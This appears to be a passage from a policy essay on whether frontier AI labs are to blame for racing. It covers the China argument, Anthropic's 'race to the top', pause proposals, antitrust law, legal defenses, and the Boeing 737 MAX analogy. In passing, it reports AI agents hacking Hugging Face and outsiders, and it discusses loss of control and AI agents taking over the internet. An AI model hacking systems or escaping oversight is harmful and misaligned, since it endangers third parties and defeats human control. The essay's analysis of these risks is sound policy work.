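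In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would go further. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and govern the pace of frontier AI. Cimino had said that some of these ideas were too new to appear in the draft. If Anthropic lobbies hard for them, it will be trying to reduce competitive pressure that it helped create.

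### The argument that China must not win

The US government's case against slowing down is about China. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," Bessent said in September 2026, as Axios reported. He gave the warning shortly before talks with Beijing (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Amodei is much more worried about safety than Hegseth appears to be, but he also cites the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first as a reason not to pause.

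Technology companies have used this argument to oppose regulation. Law professors Arbel and Tokson report that the head of an industry group said a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules was important in the race against China. A lobbyist said differing state laws would only slow the country down. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race can give "a convenient alibi to labs that deprioritize safety".

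Some scholars argue that the idea of the race began in the West. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, argues that people in the United States and allied countries began to describe a race with China for superintelligence when there was little evidence that China's government was racing for it. Chinese leaders, he argues, wanted strong AI companies and useful applications rather than superintelligence.

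Arbel and Tokson explain how such a story can come true. When one country invests heavily because it fears another, the other sees a threat and invests too. Each then has evidence that its fears were justified. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and the two labs that kept moving up their launch dates were in much the same situation.

Even if the race began as a story, Chinese labs now seem to be serious competitors. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months behind, and a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at hacking. Both pieces of evidence come from Anthropic, which wants strict controls on selling advanced chips to China, and the comparison with Mythos covers only one skill. But a gap of less than a year is too small for an American lab to dismiss Chinese competition as an excuse invented by lobbyists.

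A small gap doesn't show that racing works, though. If Chinese companies keep up partly by copying American models, faster American progress speeds them up too, and an American slowdown would slow them somewhat. How much they slowed would depend on how far they could get without copying, and a lab that could do original research at full speed would take the lead.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in a country's own interest. They say racing would make catastrophes more likely, including nuclear conflict, and leave safety researchers too little time to do useful work. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. In their view, countries could get most of the benefits with far less risk by cooperating, perhaps with measures to deter cheating.

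The main disagreement is about what winning the race would bring. Bessent's view makes sense if the leader could stay ahead forever and control the other side. Arbel and Tokson think rivals would soon catch up, and that a country could make its lead permanent only by using it to cripple or subjugate its competitor. They take recursive self-improvement seriously, since an AI that keeps improving itself could turn a small lead into a large one, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this improvement.

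Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026. By September, AI was starting to speed up its own development, and OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". The possibility of a decisive lead therefore deserves more weight than it did then. But recursive self-improvement also makes racing more dangerous, because the winning country might lose control of its own system. Bessent's argument holds only if the winner's advantage lasts and the winner can keep it safely.

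The US government has since softened its position. A week after saying that the United States couldn't pause, it was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. In November, Bessent described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that neither side has committed to slowing down. Still, it is hard to argue that restraint is impossible with a government the United States has begun to negotiate with.

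### The race to the top

In reply to the charge that Anthropic makes the race worse, Amodei says the company competes to change how other labs behave, a strategy he calls the race to the top. Under this strategy, Anthropic builds the technology carefully, and its rivals then copy its methods to win over employees, customers and the public. He says the aim is to show "by example that responsible practices are possible". He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

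Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei also concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall. Whether he is right depends on whether Anthropic prevents more harm by spreading careful practices than it causes by speeding up the field.

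Some practices do seem to spread, such as the safety frameworks that other labs adopted after Anthropic's. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's approach deeply flawed but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

However, the practices that spread most easily are probably those that least affect a company's competitive position. A rival can publish a framework or invite outside evaluators without falling behind in the race. Slowing down puts its position at much greater risk, and candidates who want to work on the best models may not favor a company for doing so. Labs also push each other to move faster. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

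The strategy can also weaken Anthropic's own caution. If the world is safer when Anthropic is ahead, any precaution that might put it behind can look dangerous. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case employees seemed to need for a decision that risked letting competitors get ahead. The letter gives two examples of safety policies giving way to competition. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it reversed a decision to stop offering "zero data retention", an arrangement under which an AI company doesn't store what a customer's users type.

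Zarkesh adds that the strategy gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its competitors. If OpenAI's leaders turned out to be as worried and as well-meaning as Anthropic's, Anthropic would have much less need to stay ahead of them. The company might therefore be slow to notice signs that its rivals would cooperate. This is a reason for Anthropic's leaders to check their low opinion of rivals with people outside the company, though it doesn't show that the opinion is wrong.

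Zarkesh also gives the company a lot of credit for its published safety research, its work with politicians, and costly steps such as delaying its next training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

### What the critics charge and how Amodei replies

On November 18, 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that a "rare coalition" had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the signatories, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors, employees and the public, while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

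Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, also signed, as did the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop it. People who disagree about how fast AI should develop can still agree in accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy. One signatory co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. The signatures therefore show how widespread the distrust is, but they don't help much in deciding whether the charges are true.

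The charge that Anthropic is racing is largely accurate, since it told investors that self-improving AI was central to its plans. The charge that it quietly weakened its pledges is half right, since it did weaken its promise to pause but published a long explanation at the time. Whether its lobbying was self-serving depends mostly on the draft bill, which Cimino agreed needed changes.

Amodei had answered similar charges in October, in reply to Nathan Calvin's list of nine reasons to doubt the company. The table groups those reasons by how Amodei answered them, according to Mowshowitz's summary.

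| Calvin's charges | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has signed computing deals worth $500 billion, spends heavily on speeding up AI research, and lets Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks | These are ordinary business and began before the call to pace the frontier |
| It dropped its promise to pause, and it created a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company | The changes were necessary for flexibility |
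| It told Congress that a misconfiguration, and not misaligned goals, best explained why Claude had hacked outsiders; it said that "you can't do safety from second place"; and it circulated the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

The reply that these were ordinary business decisions weakens Amodei's defense against the charge that Anthropic added to the race. Companies make ordinary business decisions for their own reasons, and a $500 billion computing deal puts pressure on rivals regardless of when the company signed it. The reply would be a good answer if Calvin had meant only that Anthropic broke a promise to slow down, since the company made these decisions before it called for pacing.

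The remark about second place also goes too far by Amodei's own account. He wrote in November that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and still influence other labs. People who believe safety is impossible from second place will find it much harder to accept any loss of position.

Coxon had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he complained that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. In his view, a company should have "extraordinary confidence" that no better course exists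 before it tries to solve alignment in a hurry.

Anthropic's reasoning is more dangerous in one respect than racing for profit. A company that races because it thinks everyone else is irresponsible has a reason to continue even at a loss, when a company racing for profit may stop. Several companies can hold that belief about one another at the same time.

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), describes a September television interview in which the host, Anderson Cooper, asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei responded that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concern about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately, and his original posts support him, since they named both companies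 and criticized Anthropic's reasoning in particular.

Soares doesn't claim to know whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one might build it more safely than others would. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do "everything in your power to *change the circumstances*." Taken literally, that is too demanding, because Amodei could always give another speech or Anthropic make another sacrifice. A more workable version would require a lab to work seriously for shared limits and to avoid making the race worse when it easily can.

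Anthropic partly meets this weaker standard. It has called for laws on pacing and for coordination with China on safety, brought in outside evaluators, and delayed its own training. But it also circulated a bill that would override state laws and suggested that safety requires being in first place, both of which it could have avoided without giving up much.

### How much pressure each lab found and how much it made

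Nobody has measured how much of the pressure on each lab comes from its own decisions, so any estimate is a rough judgment. The order in which the labs entered the race still matters a good deal.

Google has the best claim that the pressure came from outside. It had a strong position in 2015 and no obvious reason to hurry, and others then founded companies to challenge it. But Google was partly responsible for the pressure, since its purchase of DeepMind helped alarm Altman and Musk, and its research gave OpenAI the design it needed.

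When OpenAI started, one powerful company was in the lead, and OpenAI made the contest much closer. It later released models that showed its competitors what to copy. Two of its current rivals, Anthropic and xAI, exist partly because people who helped build OpenAI lost confidence in it. If OpenAI has also worked to defeat audits that would bind those rivals, as Bores says, it has both created much of the competition and helped keep it unregulated.

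OpenAI and Google were already racing when Anthropic entered, so Anthropic bears the least responsibility of the three for how the race began. Its share of the responsibility has grown since, because it moved from following the frontier to leading it and its leaders chose how much computing power to buy. It has also done more than many companies would to encourage common rules, which should count in its favor.

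American AI labs have added to the rivalry between the United States and China and to the hostility to regulation in Washington, though they created neither. They gave Chinese labs models to copy, and some of the industry's lobbyists helped persuade politicians that safety rules would let China win.

The labs' claim is strongest for decisions they must make within days. When Google announces a launch on Monday, OpenAI's managers have to deal with it, regardless of what their company did in 2015. The claim is weaker for pressure that builds over years, because the same executives had many chances to reduce it. If Anthropic shortens a safety test in 2027 because it needs revenue to pay for its computers, its leaders will be under real pressure, but that pressure will come from contracts they signed.

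## Whether labs could agree to slow down

A lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, but it would lose much less if they all slowed down together. In 2026 many people at the labs began asking for a way to do that. US law makes it risky for rivals to sign such an agreement, though they can legally do much of the preparation.

### What lab employees asked for in July

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, according to the full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

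The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with an outside party to check that everyone complied, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said of the many signatories he had talked to (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Almost nobody from Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, seems to have signed. According to a rough count that thezvi reproduces, the signatories on the first evening made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. On an early copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, almost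 a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

The statement is weak evidence that the labs are in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Senior people at rival companies said they might want everyone to slow down together, but signing didn't commit them to anything.

Soares, who warns against building superintelligence at all, thought the statement was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as much as experts disagree about AI, officials would close it immediately. thezvi replied that the cautious wording let people with very different views of the danger sign the same request. That is probably true, but the signatories did not specify any danger that would justify slowing down, so any lab can endorse the statement and keep saying that the time has not come.

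### Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism

Anthropic had gone somewhat further on June 4, when it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Marina Favaro, who heads internal research, and Jack Clark wrote its blog post, "When AI Builds Itself" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They were worried about recursive self-improvement and said "it would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development (quoted in Scientific American).

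They also said that a real pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each lab would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

Anthropic also wrote in the post that if other developers near the frontier verifiably slowed down or paused, "we expect that we would" do so too. This conditional commitment is a forecast, which is weaker than a promise, but few companies have said publicly that they would stop work on their main product if their competitors did.

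### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that the labs should now slow down. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI might go wrong. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

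By "pacing" he doesn't mean halting training. He means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives an outside team ongoing access like an employee's, so that the team can check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
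- **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some useful forms of this are "legally challenging" and need government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

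Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators whatever other labs do, and asked governments to require them everywhere. The evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but rivals could trust them to confirm that Anthropic had slowed down. The steps in the plan that would limit speed all need other companies or governments, although Anthropic did delay a training run on its own two months later.

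### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes scarce and both can charge more. American antitrust law exists largely to prevent deals like this.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains how the same law could apply to AI. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But some kinds of agreement are so often harmful that courts treat them as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. If several labs agreed not to develop or release better models for six months, a court could well treat them like the two bakeries.

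The labs might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason instead, but could still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition was dangerous in their profession.

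This is awkward for the labs, because they make much the same argument when they cite competitive pressure. But they have a better case than the engineers, whose ban covered price competition on every project, safe or not. Labs could agree to pause only when a model failed a test for a specific danger. An AI catastrophe would also mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the labs. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable for such reasons, but a company's lawyers can't count on it.

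The legal risk also depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. There is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if the labs sign a contract with one another. A middle option is for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output.

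Felstead concludes that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the labs had an illegal agreement. He says a lab's lawyers may have good reason to advise against signing, though he doesn't claim that a court would certainly strike the agreement down. Even if the federal government took no action, state attorneys general and customers could sue. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so the labs could owe $3 billion for a pause that cost customers $1 billion.

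At least one such suit already exists. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown that may have harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit makes the caution of the labs' lawyers easier to understand, though it doesn't prove that the labs agreed to anything.

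### Legal routes to an agreement

The labs could get permission in several ways.

| Route | What the labs would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A business review letter | The Justice Department tells them whether it would challenge a particular plan | It often takes months |
| New agency guidelines | A general account of which joint work the agencies accept | States and customers can still sue |
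| A law protecting joint safety work | A defense in court | Congress has to pass it |
| A law ordering labs to stop at set danger levels | Nobody can call obeying the law a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it, and the levels are hard to define |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They have since asked for public comments on the subject, and several groups urged them to cover AI safety.

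Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes an encouraging precedent. Companies once hesitated to warn their competitors about hackers because they feared antitrust suits. In April 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop them. That didn't reassure everyone, so 20 months later Congress passed a law to protect companies that share such information.

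Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress introduced a similar bill for AI on July 23, 2026. It would protect companies that coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI in order to address listed dangers, including a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the danger. That last condition could be hard to meet, because a pause might also save a lab money or protect it from a competitor about to overtake it. An article in Just Security calls abuse of the bill highly unlikely, but its writers helped develop the proposal.

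Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed an antitrust exemption for AI, though many said that official guidance would help. One, quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), doubted that, after the engineers' case, the agencies may weigh safety against competition at all. Another thought a standard-setting organization could deal with safety under existing law. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

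### What enforcement officials said in 2026

In April, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he would consider "creative solutions" but still had to crack down on unlawful cooperation, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was less receptive. In August he said that competition between AI developers looked healthy, citing their almost weekly releases (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). The same pace alarmed the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". In September, days after Amodei's essay, he gave his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulation could keep new competitors out (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious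 of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026).

By October the labs had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. The administration called this "moat-digging", or building defenses against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of big companies also objected, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

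The officials' suspicion is reasonable, since companies have often used safety as an excuse to limit competition. But it is a better argument against a broad exemption than against a narrow one under which the government learns of each delay in advance and can ask a court to stop it. Labs can't tell from the officials' remarks whether a particular plan would be legal.

### What the labs can do without permission

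The law is much less of an obstacle to other steps that would make a joint slowdown easier.

Labs can test one another's models and share what they learn about dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models and published the results. Six large companies also exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, though SpaceXAI is not a member. The group's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

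A lab can also publish the conditions under which it would stop, as long as it decides by itself. Anthropic has done so twice, in its June post and in the appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, where it promises to match competitors if all of them are careful. OpenAI, Google and Meta don't seem to have published anything as specific. OpenAI's framework instead describes when OpenAI may relax its safeguards because a rival is careless.

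However, conditional promises can fail even if every lab is sincere. If three labs each announce, "We will stop if the others stop," none of them stops, because each is waiting for the other two. They could fix this by setting a date to stop, such as the first day of the month after all three have promised. But three matching promises with a shared start date look a lot like a contract, especially if the labs discussed the wording beforehand.

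A lab can avoid some of that trouble by writing detailed terms. It could name the test result that would make it stop, how long it would wait for others to join, and what evidence of their restraint it would accept. It could even pause first for a few weeks, which Anthropic has shown it can withstand, and extend the pause only if the others follow. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause needs a trigger, an end and a judge, but it named none of them in its own conditional commitment in June.

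Finally, labs can support binding rules. American courts generally protect companies that lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. In June Amodei said the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), and OpenAI helped word the July petition. The labs' lobbying on particular bills has been less consistent, as Bores's complaint about audits and Anthropic's draft federal bill show.

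### Should the companies set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has long studied the essays of technology executives, thinks the companies should not set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei means what he says but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

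Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have those supervisors, who are backed by the threat of heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the company's backers pay them just as well, they won't be independent. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

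His objection is strongest when evaluators have to make a difficult judgment, such as whether a model is safe, because someone who hopes to be hired by the company may give it the benefit of the doubt. It is weaker when they only have to confirm that a training run has stopped, which is the kind of check a joint pause needs. Evaluators would still need enough access to notice hidden runs.

The labs can reply that they are now asking for outside rules. The July signatories addressed the US government, and Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab. When Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, signed, he wrote that his company had said democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide the pace.

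This answers the charge that the labs want to be left alone, but Karpf also objects to their influence over what the rules say. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, takes a similar view. After AI leaders signed a "constitution" for policing themselves, she called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Governments need the labs' technical knowledge to write good rules, so they can't keep the companies out entirely. But a lab that wants people to believe it has no choice but to race should be willing to accept rules it didn't write, including some that burden it more than its rivals.

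### How far the labs are to blame

The labs had a good excuse for not signing a formal agreement by the end of 2026. An agreement might have been illegal, customers had already sued over a supposed slowdown, and officials had reacted coldly to the request for an exemption. American labs also can't make Chinese companies join. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the July statement, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first, but only the two governments can make one.

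The labs have a weaker excuse for starting so late. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Even if Amodei is right that a pause would have achieved little then, the labs could have started preparing for a later one. The cybersecurity precedent suggests that getting legal permission takes well over a year, and developing ways to verify a pause may take longer. To their credit, the labs spent years asking for clearer antitrust rules on safety work, but no frontier lab explicitly called for a pause mechanism until June 2026. Three months later, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

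The labs are most to blame for how little they have settled since. They asked for a broad exemption, but they could also have sent the Justice Department a detailed plan for one narrow kind of pause and asked whether it would sue. Antitrust law gives an executive a good reason not to sign a contract with his rivals, but it doesn't explain why he hasn't told the public what would make his own company stop.

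## What executives remain answerable for

Criminal law has two defenses, duress and necessity, for people who say that pressure left them no choice. An AI executive is far more likely to face a civil lawsuit than a prosecution, but the limits that judges and legislators have put on these defenses are a useful guide to when pressure should excuse anyone.

### Duress and necessity

A person acts under duress when someone forces him to commit a crime by threatening him. American states define the defense differently, but traditionally it has four elements:

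- Someone threatened to kill or seriously injure the defendant or another person.
- The defendant reasonably believed the threat.
- The danger was immediate.
- He had no reasonable way to escape it except by committing the crime.

The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on since 1962, is more flexible about timing. Its main test is whether "a person of reasonable firmness" could have resisted. The threat must still be of unlawful force against a person. The mobsters' threat to the grocer would qualify, but a bank's threat to call in his loan would not, even if bankruptcy frightened him just as much.

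A lab whose rival is about to launch a better model faces something like the bank's threat. It may lose customers, but nobody is threatening to hurt its executives, so they can't claim duress if they cut a safety test to keep up. Almost everyone in business is under financial pressure, and if duress covered it, very few people would have to answer for the harm businesses do.

The necessity defense covers someone who breaks the law to prevent something worse, such as a lost hiker who breaks into a cabin during a blizzard. He generally has to show that the danger was imminent, that breaking in was likely to save him, that he had no lawful alternative, and that he prevented more harm than he caused. The court compares the harms itself, so his sincere belief that he chose the smaller one isn't enough.

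Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could leave the world less safe has the same form, but it would be hard to use to justify a shortened test. The lab would have to show that a more dangerous company was about to gain an important lead and that a few weeks' delay would have made the difference. It would also have to explain why it couldn't have given the model to a small group first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

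In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, although they might otherwise have starved. The government then reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. Officials can therefore reduce a punishment because of desperate pressure without accepting that the act was right.

### Pressure that people bring on themselves

People who voluntarily expose themselves to threats usually can't plead duress when the threats come. In the English case *R v Sharp* (1987), a man joined a gang of robbers. He said he wanted to back out when he saw their guns, and that one of them threatened to blow his head off. He went ahead, and another robber killed a postmaster. The Court of Appeal refused him the defense because he had joined voluntarily, knowing what kind of gang it was. In *R v Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords went further and held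 that people who choose to associate with criminals lose the defense if they should have foreseen the threats, even if they didn't.

The Model Penal Code is more lenient. A defendant who recklessly put himself in the situation loses the duress defense completely, but one who was merely careless loses it only for crimes that require no more than carelessness. The Code treats necessity similarly. Someone who carelessly starts a fire and has to destroy a neighbor's fence to stop it may have been right to destroy the fence, but he can still be guilty of an offense based on his carelessness.

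The reason for the rule applies to starting an AI company as well as to joining a gang, even though starting a company is legal and usually has good aims. Someone who can see the pressure coming has a chance to avoid it, so we can fairly judge him for that earlier choice. If Anthropic's leaders later cut a test because they need money for the computing contracts they signed, they can't say the need surprised them. Altman could foresee a race with Google in 2015, but he could hardly have foreseen a particular launch nine years later, so OpenAI's founding is a much weaker reason to deny its managers an excuse today.

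### What care requires when the whole industry is careless

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody is harmed as a result, even if the harm was unintended. A lab that cuts testing from six weeks to one might argue that its rivals also test for a week, so its care was normal for the industry.

The best-known reply comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the captains missed forecasts that would have led a careful captain to seek shelter. Hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, writing that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". He reasoned that radios were cheap and reliable, and that a whole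 industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Common practice still counts as evidence. If every lab tests for a week, a jury may suspect that longer tests are impractical or reveal little. The ruling also applies most clearly when a precaution is already known, as radios were. A lab has a stronger defense if nobody yet knows how to test for a danger, although it then has to explain why it released the model without knowing whether the danger was present.

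In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose five more weeks of testing would cost a lab $300 million in profit. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance the model has a flaw that would do $40 billion of damage, and that the extra testing would catch the flaw half the time. The extra testing would prevent $400 million of harm on average, so skipping it would be negligent under Hand's test.

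Now suppose a rival is about to launch, which raises the lab's cost of waiting to $500 million. By the same standard, the lab may skip the five weeks of tests. It would be odd if companies owed the public less care whenever they competed harder. One answer is that most of the profit the lab loses goes to its rival, since customers still get a model from somebody. If $400 million moves to the rival, the delay costs society only $100 million, and the tests are worth doing. Courts rarely calculate this precisely, and legal scholars disagree about whose costs to count.

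Negligence law also allows for emergencies. In California, a driver who swerves to avoid a falling tree doesn't have to choose as well as someone with time to think. But the emergency must put somebody in danger of immediate injury, and the driver must not have caused it. A surprise launch by Google gives OpenAI's managers little time to respond, but it endangers only the company's sales.

Someone who acts reasonably may still have to pay for the damage they cause. During a storm at Duluth in 1905, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock, and the waves repeatedly threw it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court held in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910) that the crew had been right to stay, but that the ship's owner owed the dock's owner $500 because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Similarly, Anthropic could be right that continuing is safer than pausing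 and still have to pay when one of its models does damage.

### Boeing and the race with Airbus

Boeing's 737 MAX is in one way a closer match for the AI labs than the shuttle is, because the pressure came from a commercial rival. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with much more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing was considering a new plane. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets, and within weeks Boeing formally decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead.

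The engines were larger and sat farther forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. False sensor data triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In a September 2020 report on the plane, Democratic staff of the House transportation committee found "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo, which led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. They also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety.

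Boeing created some of the pressure itself. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX required simulator training for pilots. That gave Boeing's staff a strong reason to avoid anything that might lead the FAA to require the training, including fully explaining MCAS to the agency.

The case is evidence that competition changes decisions, but not that Boeing had no acceptable alternative. Matching the A320neo didn't require software that relied on one sensor. After the crashes, Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors that had been on the plane all along. Boeing's leaders also have a weaker claim to ignorance about the second crash than about the first. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. Boeing kept the planes in service while it worked on a fix.

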